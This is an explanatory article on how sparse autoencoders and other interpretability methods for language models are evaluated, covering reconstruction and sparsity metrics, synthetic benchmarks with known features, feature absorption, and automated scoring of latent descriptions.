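# Evaluating interpretability methods without ground truth about model internals

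## What interpretability methods claim, and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent and compute as they turn an input into an output. Much current work concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the model's weights, often billions of them. Anyone with access to the model can read every number inside it without knowing how it produces its answers.

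*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to interpreting a neural network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept, such as "this sentence is in French", and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Both approaches produce claims about the model's internals, but for a real language model there are no known correct answers to check those claims against.

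### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries.

The obvious thing to interpret is a single neuron, one entry of such a vector, but neurons in real networks mostly respond to more than one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with an easier case, an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. By contrast, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary by the AI company Anthropic of its own research, describes one neuron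 in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

Many researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many entries of the vector at once, and a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept the model uses. If features simply add up, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries has the form

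$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength on this token. Most of the $a_j$ are zero, because any one token involves only a few concepts.

The superposition hypothesis is that $m$, the number of features, is much larger than $n$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the features have to overlap. For example, three features can fit in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, with directions $\mathbf{v}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{v}_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $\mathbf{v}_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. We read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. If only $\mathbf{v}_1$ is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values gives the right answer. If $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$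 are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so each feature's reading is half its true strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero.

Overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. It causes even less in thousands of dimensions, where a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular. The example also reproduces polysemanticity, because the first entry of the vector changes with each of the three features.

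Superposition remains a hypothesis about language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons. They also collect cases in which a concept does not seem to lie along a single direction. Their definition of a feature therefore allows any structure in activation space, but it sets a stricter functional requirement that the feature's activation both predict the concept and causally influence it.

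### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a great many, a second network might learn to undo the sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

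$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{z}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent, one unit of the autoencoder. To compute a latent, the encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with one row of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and adds an offset from $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ then sets negative values to zero, and some variants also set all but the largest values to zero. The columns of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ are directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one per latent. The decoder adds these directions, weighted by the latents, to a constant term, so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i$. Apart from the constant term, this has the same form as the sum of features above. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$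 while keeping the number of active latents low.

As an example, suppose the three directions in the plane are both the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and the offsets are zero. For the activation $(2, 0)$, the encoder's comparisons give 2, −1 and −1, which $\sigma$ turns into latents of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 and recovers $(2, 0)$ exactly. For the activation $\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2$, which is $(0.5, 0.87)$, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder therefore combines the right two directions at half the right strength and returns $(0.25, 0.43)$.

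Real autoencoders do the same thing at a different scale. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders with 73,728 latents for the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation, with between 80 and 320 latents active on an average token. *Towards monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a much smaller model, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

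For each of these latents, the researcher has a direction and a record of the tokens on which it was active, but no name. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages where the latent was most active and writes a short description, such as "legal terminology". The latent may or may not match a feature of the model, so "latent" and "feature" are not interchangeable.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

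Someone who presents the "legal terminology" latent could be claiming any of three things, and papers do not always make clear which.

One claim is that the latent is a true feature, meaning that the model has its own unit for legal terminology and the latent matches it. Barez and colleagues formalize this by supposing that a sparse process generates the activations, $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{D}^{*}\mathbf{z}^{*} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\mathbf{D}^{*}$ is the true dictionary, $\mathbf{z}^{*}$ holds the true feature strengths and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. The method succeeds if it recovers $\mathbf{D}^{*}$ and $\mathbf{z}^{*}$, apart from the order and scale of the features. Direct evidence for this claim would come from comparing the learned dictionary with $\mathbf{D}^{*}$.

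A more modest claim is that the description predicts behaviour. At a minimum, someone given only the words "legal terminology" should be able to tell where in new text the latent will be active. A stricter test is whether they can predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues propose scoring explanations by the share of correct predictions people make with the explanation minus the share they make without it. The subtraction removes credit for predictions people could have made without the explanation. The two tests can give different results, because a description may fit a latent perfectly while the model makes no use of that latent's direction in producing its output.

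To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers often try steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. In the simplest form, they replace $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction under test and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A researcher might add the "legal terminology" direction while the model writes a recipe, and see whether the recipe begins to read like a contract. If it does but also becomes incoherent, the direction affects more than its description covers. Researchers can also remove the direction, and if legal phrasing persists, the model has some other way of producing it.

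The remaining claim is that the method helps someone do a task. Evidence for this claim should come from a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as finding the emails in an inbox that threaten a lawsuit. A good score alone is weak evidence, since the task may be easy. The method must also beat a baseline, which is a simpler method given the same data and budget. For the inbox, the baseline could be a search for words like "attorney".

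A more serious baseline for the same task is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input. Given a thousand emails that people have labeled threatening or harmless, the probe learns a weight for each entry of the activation, adds up the weighted entries, and flags an email when the total passes a threshold. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe requires a chosen concept and labeled examples in advance. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

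Evidence for one of these claims transfers only partly to the others. A latent could sort the inbox well by tracking something merely correlated with legal threats, without being a feature of the model, and a true feature could be useless for the inbox if word search already works. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve practical goals with it. By that definition, true features matter as a means to prediction and usefulness. Not everyone would accept the definition, but it has the advantage that researchers could test whether it is met.

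### Why true features have no direct check

Image classifiers can be checked directly. People label each photograph, for example as "elephant", and the classifier's accuracy is the share of photographs on which its label matches theirs. People may make mistakes or disagree about borderline pictures, but they can see what they are labelling.

No one has ground-truth labels for the features inside a language model. A person can label a passage as French, but that doesn't show how the model represents it. The model might have one unit for French, separate units for French spelling and French cookery, or a unit for something people have no word for. Similarly, the label "elephant" settles whether an image classifier's output is right but doesn't label its neurons. Researchers also can't fill in the labels by asking how a person would do the task. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network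 that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. An annotator who expected the network to add as people do would have looked for something like carrying digits.

Activations alone do not necessarily identify the right dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. One autoencoder learns six matching latents and reconstructs a blue square as $\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}$. Another learns nine latents, one for each combination, and has a single direction for "blue square" that equals the same sum. Both reconstruct every activation exactly. The second is sparser, with one active latent instead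 of two, so training with a sparsity penalty will tend to produce it, even though the network was defined to have six features.

Dictionary learning theory guarantees that the dictionary can be recovered if the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. If they overlap heavily, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is likely unavoidable in large language models. They add that two autoencoders with the same design and training data can learn substantially different dictionaries because they start from different random values.

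The discussion so far assumes that a correct dictionary exists, which is also disputed. According to Leask and colleagues, *Towards monosemanticity* conjectured that a sufficiently large autoencoder might find a set of "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones, and they argue that autoencoders do not find such a set. One problem is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, where a larger dictionary has three, for letters, digits and encoded text. It is hard to see what would make either size correct. They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete, while large ones contain compounds, such as an "Einstein" latent that can be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They leave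 open whether canonical units exist and could be found by another method.

Some researchers go further and suggest that features may emerge from interactions between parts of the network rather than exist as stored objects. Barez and colleagues take no firm side, but they note that researchers partly choose the level at which they describe a mechanism. They also describe three attempts to explain how some networks, far smaller than any modern language model, learned to perform group operations, an abstract relative of arithmetic. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a framework that incorporated them. This history is consistent with either slow progress towards a single right answer or the possibility that several descriptions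 will always fit.

Even if several dictionaries are equally legitimate, a latent's label can still be wrong. Labelling a latent "blue" would be a mistake under any view if removing its direction left everything the network does with blue objects unchanged. Steering and removal can expose errors of that kind, but they cannot replace ground truth. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. As Barez and colleagues caution, that success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

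Much of the evaluation of sparse autoencoders therefore relies on proxy metrics, which are easy to compute. Researchers assume, without direct proof, that these scores track the quality of an interpretation. A typical one is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder's reconstruction reproduces. Computing it requires no labels and no judgement about which features are real, but in the coloured shapes example, the dictionary of six and the dictionary of nine both get a perfect score.

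## Reconstruction and sparsity scores, checked against known features

In the coloured shapes example, the wrong dictionary gets a perfect explained variance, but a made-up network with six features can't show how much this matters in practice. Two research teams have since generated much larger artificial datasets, in which they specified every feature, and compared the usual scores with what autoencoders learned.

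### What training minimizes and what researchers report

In the standard design, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser autoencoder and a worse reconstruction. The decoder's directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could halve every latent, double the length of every direction, and lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

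Researchers would prefer to penalize L0, the number of active latents. But training works by small adjustments, and L0 changes only in jumps, so it gives no signal about which way to adjust. They penalize the sum of the latents' values instead, which introduces an error called shrinkage. Suppose an activation is exactly $2\mathbf{d}$, and the dictionary contains $\mathbf{d}$. Using that latent at strength $z$ gives a loss of $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent settles at 1.8 instead of 2, so the autoencoder has the right direction but understates its strength.

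Later designs control sparsity more directly. TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. Matryoshka autoencoders add a requirement on reconstruction. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

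Once training is finished, researchers report L0 as the measure of sparsity. For reconstruction, a common choice is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation. Errors in every direction count equally, though the model may ignore some directions and depend heavily on others. A further score therefore brings in the model itself. Researchers run the model with reconstructions in place of the real activations at one layer, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The measure of prediction is cross-entropy (CE), which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. "Loss recovered" puts the result on a percentage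 scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{autoencoder}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zeros}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\text{CE}_{\text{zeros}}$ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activations.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that show how this works. The largest model in the paper, Gemma-7B, had a loss of 2.54 on the test text. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with zeros raised the loss to 19.59, and replacing them with the reconstructions of one autoencoder raised it to 2.78. The loss recovered is therefore $1 - 0.24/17.05$, or 98.6%. A second autoencoder with nearly the same L0 raised the loss to 3.03 and recovered 97.2%. The second autoencoder increased the loss by about twice as much as the first, although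 the percentages differ by only 1.4 points.

Percentages from different parts of the model are even harder to compare. Zeroing the output of one component in layer 20 raised the loss only to 2.69. An autoencoder for that component scored 87.8%, although it raised the loss by less than a tenth as much as the autoencoder that scored 98.6% above. At an attention component in layer 27, an autoencoder with almost no active latents scored 121%, because replacing the component's output with its average happened to improve the model's predictions on this text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out the scaling problem and suggest reporting the raw rise in loss instead.

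### The trade-off curve and Gated SAEs

Neither kind of score means much alone, since any autoencoder can reconstruct better by using more latents. So researchers train autoencoders of each design with different values of $\lambda$ and plot reconstruction against L0, which gives a curve for each design. A new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at every L0. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used L0 and loss recovered in 2023, and researchers compared new designs on curves of this kind in 2024.

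Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced Gated SAEs, observed that an encoder both determines which latents are active and estimates how strong each one is. The sparsity penalty is necessary for selecting latents but distorts the strength estimates. A Gated SAE therefore uses separate paths for the two tasks and applies the penalty only to the path that selects latents.

Gated SAEs improved the curve substantially, matching the standard design with half the L0 at many of the places the team tested. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, for example, a Gated SAE gave a loss of 3.03 with an average of 12.3 active latents. A standard autoencoder needed 27.8 to do as well, even with a dictionary 50% larger, which the team allowed because Gated SAEs take more computation to train. Shrinkage also nearly disappeared. On the team's measure, where 1 means no bias, the standard autoencoder scored 0.88 and the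 Gated SAE 1.00.

To test whether the latents were also easier to understand, the team asked raters to judge a random sample without telling them which design each latent came from. Raters gave a latent 0 if they found no explanation for its behaviour, 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.06$). The sample was only 342 latents, and the raters were the researchers and their colleagues, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the ratings showed no improvement comparable to the gain in reconstruction at the same sparsity. The team cautiously concluded that such a gain need not make an autoencoder more useful for interpretability.

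A curve can also move for reasons that have little to do with the design. Some latents, called dead latents, never activate on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost none when they trained on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% when they used the same settings on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. With 70% of its latents dead, a dictionary of 32,000 can represent at most 9,600 concepts. They traced much of the problem to a large constant offset in the activations, which they removed by subtracting the average activation before training. The problem also affects language models. Among the standard autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one with 3% of its latents alive recovered 90.7% of the loss, and one with 88% alive recovered 97.2% at a similar L0. If a new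 design were compared with the first of these, the gap would come largely from a failed training run.

### Feature absorption

Learning the wrong latents can also give a good position on the curve. Suppose the model has two features at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for "snake". If we ignore everything else the model represents, we can write each activation as two numbers, the strengths of these features in that order. The token "sun" has the activation $(1, 0)$ and "snake" has $(1, 1)$.

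A dictionary that matches the model has the directions $(1, 0)$ for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for "snake". On the word "snake", both latents are active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the snake direction is rotated to $(0.71, 0.71)$, it includes the letter, and the snake latent alone reproduces $(1, 1)$ exactly at strength 1.41. The penalty then falls to $1.41\lambda$, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays off. An ordinary encoder can keep it off by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "snake".

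Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the rotated one is sparser because it uses one latent on "snake" where the other uses two. However, its "starts with S" latent no longer detects "snake". If 5 of every 100 words that start with S are "snake", the latent misses those 5. The same can happen with "silver", "September" and any other word that has its own latent, and each time the sparsity penalty falls and the letter latent misses more words.

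Researchers call this feature absorption. It happens when one feature never occurs without another, as "snake" never occurs without an initial S. If the animal sometimes appeared without the letter, the rotated dictionary would reconstruct those cases badly, which would push training to keep the directions separate. Absorption is also hard to notice, because a person who reads the passages where the letter latent is most active will find only words that start with S and label the latent "starts with S".

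*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It tested first-letter features, which are useful here because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. The team first had to distinguish absorption from feature splitting, as in the base64 example. They trained a classifier to recognize each letter using only the $k$ best latents and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that start with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with the letter that are flagged). Adding a second latent barely changed F1 for N but raised it sharply for L, so the team concluded that the L feature had split. They identified the split latents for each letter before calculating how often absorption occurred.

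Absorption was more common in wider or sparser autoencoders. Yet a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better at a given L0, and a lower L0 at the same reconstruction quality counts as progress. An autoencoder can therefore score better on the trade-off curve while its latents become less reliable detectors of the concepts they seem to represent.

### Explained variance beside recovered features

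First letters are unusual in having labels that anyone can check. To check a whole dictionary at once, Korznikov and colleagues generated the activations themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 randomly selected features at varying strengths. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas autoencoders for real models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions.

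They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on the data, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. These were the correct values for this data, but nobody knows the correct values for a real model. To score recovery, they matched each true feature to the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

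In the simpler version of the experiment, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a learned direction with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the hard limit on each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information to find the true dictionary, yet the other three designs reached a respectable score with a different one.

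In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others, as concepts are in text. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs had the same explained variance, 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common ones, because explained variance averages over activations, and a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to it. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can get a fairly high score while missing nine features in ten. The missing features could be the ones that matter to someone searching a model for a rare behaviour.

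### SynthSAEBench

Features in the toy experiment switch on independently, so it leaves out relations between concepts, such as the one between "snake" and "starts with S". *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes such relations in a larger artificial dataset, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once.

The generator draws a number for each feature from a standard normal distribution and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to appear 10% of the time has a threshold of 1.28, which a tenth of draws exceed. The generator correlates the features by basing the draws on 25 shared random factors, so features that depend on the same factor tend to switch on together.

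The generator then applies a hierarchy to about two thirds of the features, which belong to 128 family trees. A child can be active only if its parent is. The artificial features have no meanings, but a similar tree might have "animal" at the top, "dog" and "bird" below it, and "golden retriever" below "dog". If "animal" is off, the generator switches off everything beneath it. If "animal", "dog" and "bird" are all active, it keeps either "dog" or "bird" at random, because siblings exclude each other. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. The generator raises the children's initial probabilities to make up for the cases it removes. Finally, it multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results and a constant offset.

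Scoring is stricter than in the toy experiment. If each true feature simply takes its nearest latent, one latent can count as the match for several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and report the average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i|$$

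MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the learned and true directions in each pair. Suppose two latents both point towards "dog". Only one can be paired with "dog", so the other must be paired with a feature it matches less well, which lowers the average.

A latent with the right direction may still activate at the wrong times. The benchmark therefore also treats each latent as a detector of its closest true feature and calculates its F1 score. Absorption would lower recall, since the parent feature's latent would stay off on examples where a child feature's latent activates instead.

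The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same to be true of autoencoders trained on real models. The best design they tested, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Matryoshka also had the highest MCC despite poor explained variance, so a low reconstruction score did not rule out good latents.

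Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, reconstructing activations best but scoring poorly on feature recovery. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once, whereas Matching Pursuit chooses them one at a time. At each of $k$ steps, it takes the dictionary direction that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts that direction's contribution. If a chosen direction is slightly wrong, some other direction will usually overlap with the remainder, and adding it reduces the error whether or not its feature was present.

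To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs. For Matching Pursuit, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell, so the autoencoder would have appeared to improve if judged only by reconstruction, even though it was recovering the features less accurately.

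*Towards monosemanticity* suggested that powerful dictionary methods might be "too strong", because they could find structure in activations that the model itself can't read. A simple encoder resembles the model's own layers, so it might be more likely to find features that the model uses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regarded this as an open question. The Matching Pursuit result fits the worry that a more powerful encoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. But the artificial data contains no model that reads the activations, so it can't test the claim about what a model can use.

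Reconstruction and recovery also diverged when the researchers made features more correlated. Explained variance rose for most designs while F1 fell slightly, probably because one latent can cover two features that usually appear together. Even when the true features are known, the result can depend on how recovery is measured. When the researchers made the strength of each feature vary more, MCC improved and F1 got worse. Strong activations made the directions easier to learn, but weak activations became hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

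Korznikov and colleagues later ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, measuring recovery as the average similarity between each feature and its closest match. Here $k$ is the target number of active latents.

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
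| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The levels of explained variance are misleading again, since a value of 0.80 accompanies a recovery score of only 0.32. But at $k=20$ the design with the higher explained variance always has the higher recovery, and at $k=100$ the only exception is a near tie. So explained variance can sometimes rank designs correctly even when its value is a poor guide to how many features they found.

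Matryoshka ranks last in this table but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. The teams used different measures of recovery and different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of dead latents. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Agreement on the true features therefore does not guarantee a reliable ranking of designs.

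### From artificial data to real models

Both datasets assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. For a language model, that assumption is part of what is in dispute.

The toy experiment is a counterexample to the argument that an autoencoder with high explained variance must have found the true features. Defending that argument for a real model would require identifying a property of real activations that the toy data lacks, and showing that it makes good reconstruction depend on recovering the true features. Correlation and hierarchy are natural candidates, but there is still a gap between reconstruction and recovery in SynthSAEBench, which has both.

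It is harder to say whether autoencoders fail to find the features of real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a design that fails when the linear assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work when it may not hold. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic version of their toy experiment could only be harder. Both arguments require the artificial data to be easier than real activations in every way that matters, which is doubtful for the toy experiment. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while SynthSAEBench has 34 in 768. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate overlap as growing with $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, which implies that the toy features overlap about two and a half times as much as those in SynthSAEBench. They estimate that SynthSAEBench itself is about as crowded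 as Gemma-2-2B would be with a billion features. Some of the failure in the toy experiment may therefore come from crowding that a real model would not have.

SynthSAEBench has better evidence of realism, because it reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on benchmarks, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally, and supervised probes beat autoencoders. This evidence is meaningful but indirect, because the results on language models come from proxy metrics, which themselves need checking, and data with a different structure might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that they do not know the right number of features or how strongly features should correlate or overlap.

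They nevertheless conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the hypothesis that features are linear. The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. It shows that autoencoders would have trouble even if the hypothesis were true, but not whether the hypothesis is true. If it is false, real models would present both problems.

Success on artificial data is even weaker evidence. TopK achieved near-perfect recovery on such data, but when Korznikov and colleagues trained it on Gemma-2-2B, versions with randomly fixed parts remained competitive with it. The same was true of the other designs. The team concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data.

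All of these tests are hardest to apply to a concept that does not lie along a single direction. Some researchers have proposed that certain features form curved surfaces in activation space, with different points representing different values of the concept. An autoencoder might cover such a surface with many latents, each accurate for a small part of it, and there would be no single true direction to compare them with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such features to the benchmark but expect the results to be difficult to score.

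## Feature descriptions scored by language models, and tests against random controls

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if nobody knows what its latents respond to, so researchers also score written descriptions of the latents. They can do this on a real language model by running more text through it and checking where each latent is active. Checking 73,728 latents by hand would take too long, so one language model writes the descriptions and another tests them to produce the automated interpretability score.

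### How the scoring works

The procedure that Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B is typical. For each latent, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to briefly describe what they had in common. They then assembled a test set of 50 passages on which the latent was active, at varying strengths, and 50 random passages on which it was inactive. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description, predicted whether the latent would be active on each passage. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

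Suppose the description is "legal terminology" and there are six test passages. The predictor gives each passage a confidence that the latent is active.

| Passage | Latent active? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenant shall indemnify the landlord" | Yes | 0.9 |
| "Pursuant to clause 4 of this agreement" | Yes | 0.8 |
| "Payment falls due on 1 March" | Yes | 0.4 |
| "The jury heard from two witnesses" | No | 0.6 |
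| "The train was twenty minutes late" | No | 0.2 |
| "Add the flour and stir" | No | 0.1 |

If a confidence above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the latent is active, four of the six predictions are right, for an accuracy of 0.67. Another common score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), requires no threshold. Across all pairs of one active and one inactive passage, it is the share in which the active passage got the higher confidence. Eight of the nine pairs here are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect predictor would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

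Both mistakes occur because "legal terminology" is too broad a description of a latent that responds to the language of contracts. The problem shows up only because the test happens to include the jury passage. If we replace that passage with a football report given a confidence of 0.1, accuracy rises to 0.83 and AUROC to 1. Random text contains few passages that fit the description without activating the latent, so a description can be much too broad and still score well.

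The prediction step has several versions. In the original, which Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023, the predictor estimates how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use classification tasks that need less. In "detection", the predictor identifies the passages that contain an activating token. In "fuzzing", it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

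All of these versions test only whether a description fits a latent's activity, not whether well-described latents are also better for steering.

### Weighting latents by how often they activate

Researchers usually report the average score of a random sample of an autoencoder's latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected to this average in a post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), arguing that an uninterpretable latent matters more if it is active often. Someone who looks at which latents are active on a sentence will see the frequent ones repeatedly and may never see most of the others.

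They illustrate the point with a deliberately bad autoencoder. Most of its latents each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, which is easy to describe. The rest are just numerous enough to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and they are as hard to interpret as the activation was. Suppose 9,000 latents detect token pairs, each scoring 0.95 and active on one token in 10,000, while another 1,000 copy the activation's 1,000 entries, each scoring 0.1 and active on every token. The ordinary average score is 0.865, although the autoencoder has explained almost nothing.

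Their solution is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by its frequency $f_i$, the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

In the example, the frequencies of the 9,000 pair detectors add up to 0.9, while those of the 1,000 copying latents add up to 1,000, so the weighted score is 0.10.

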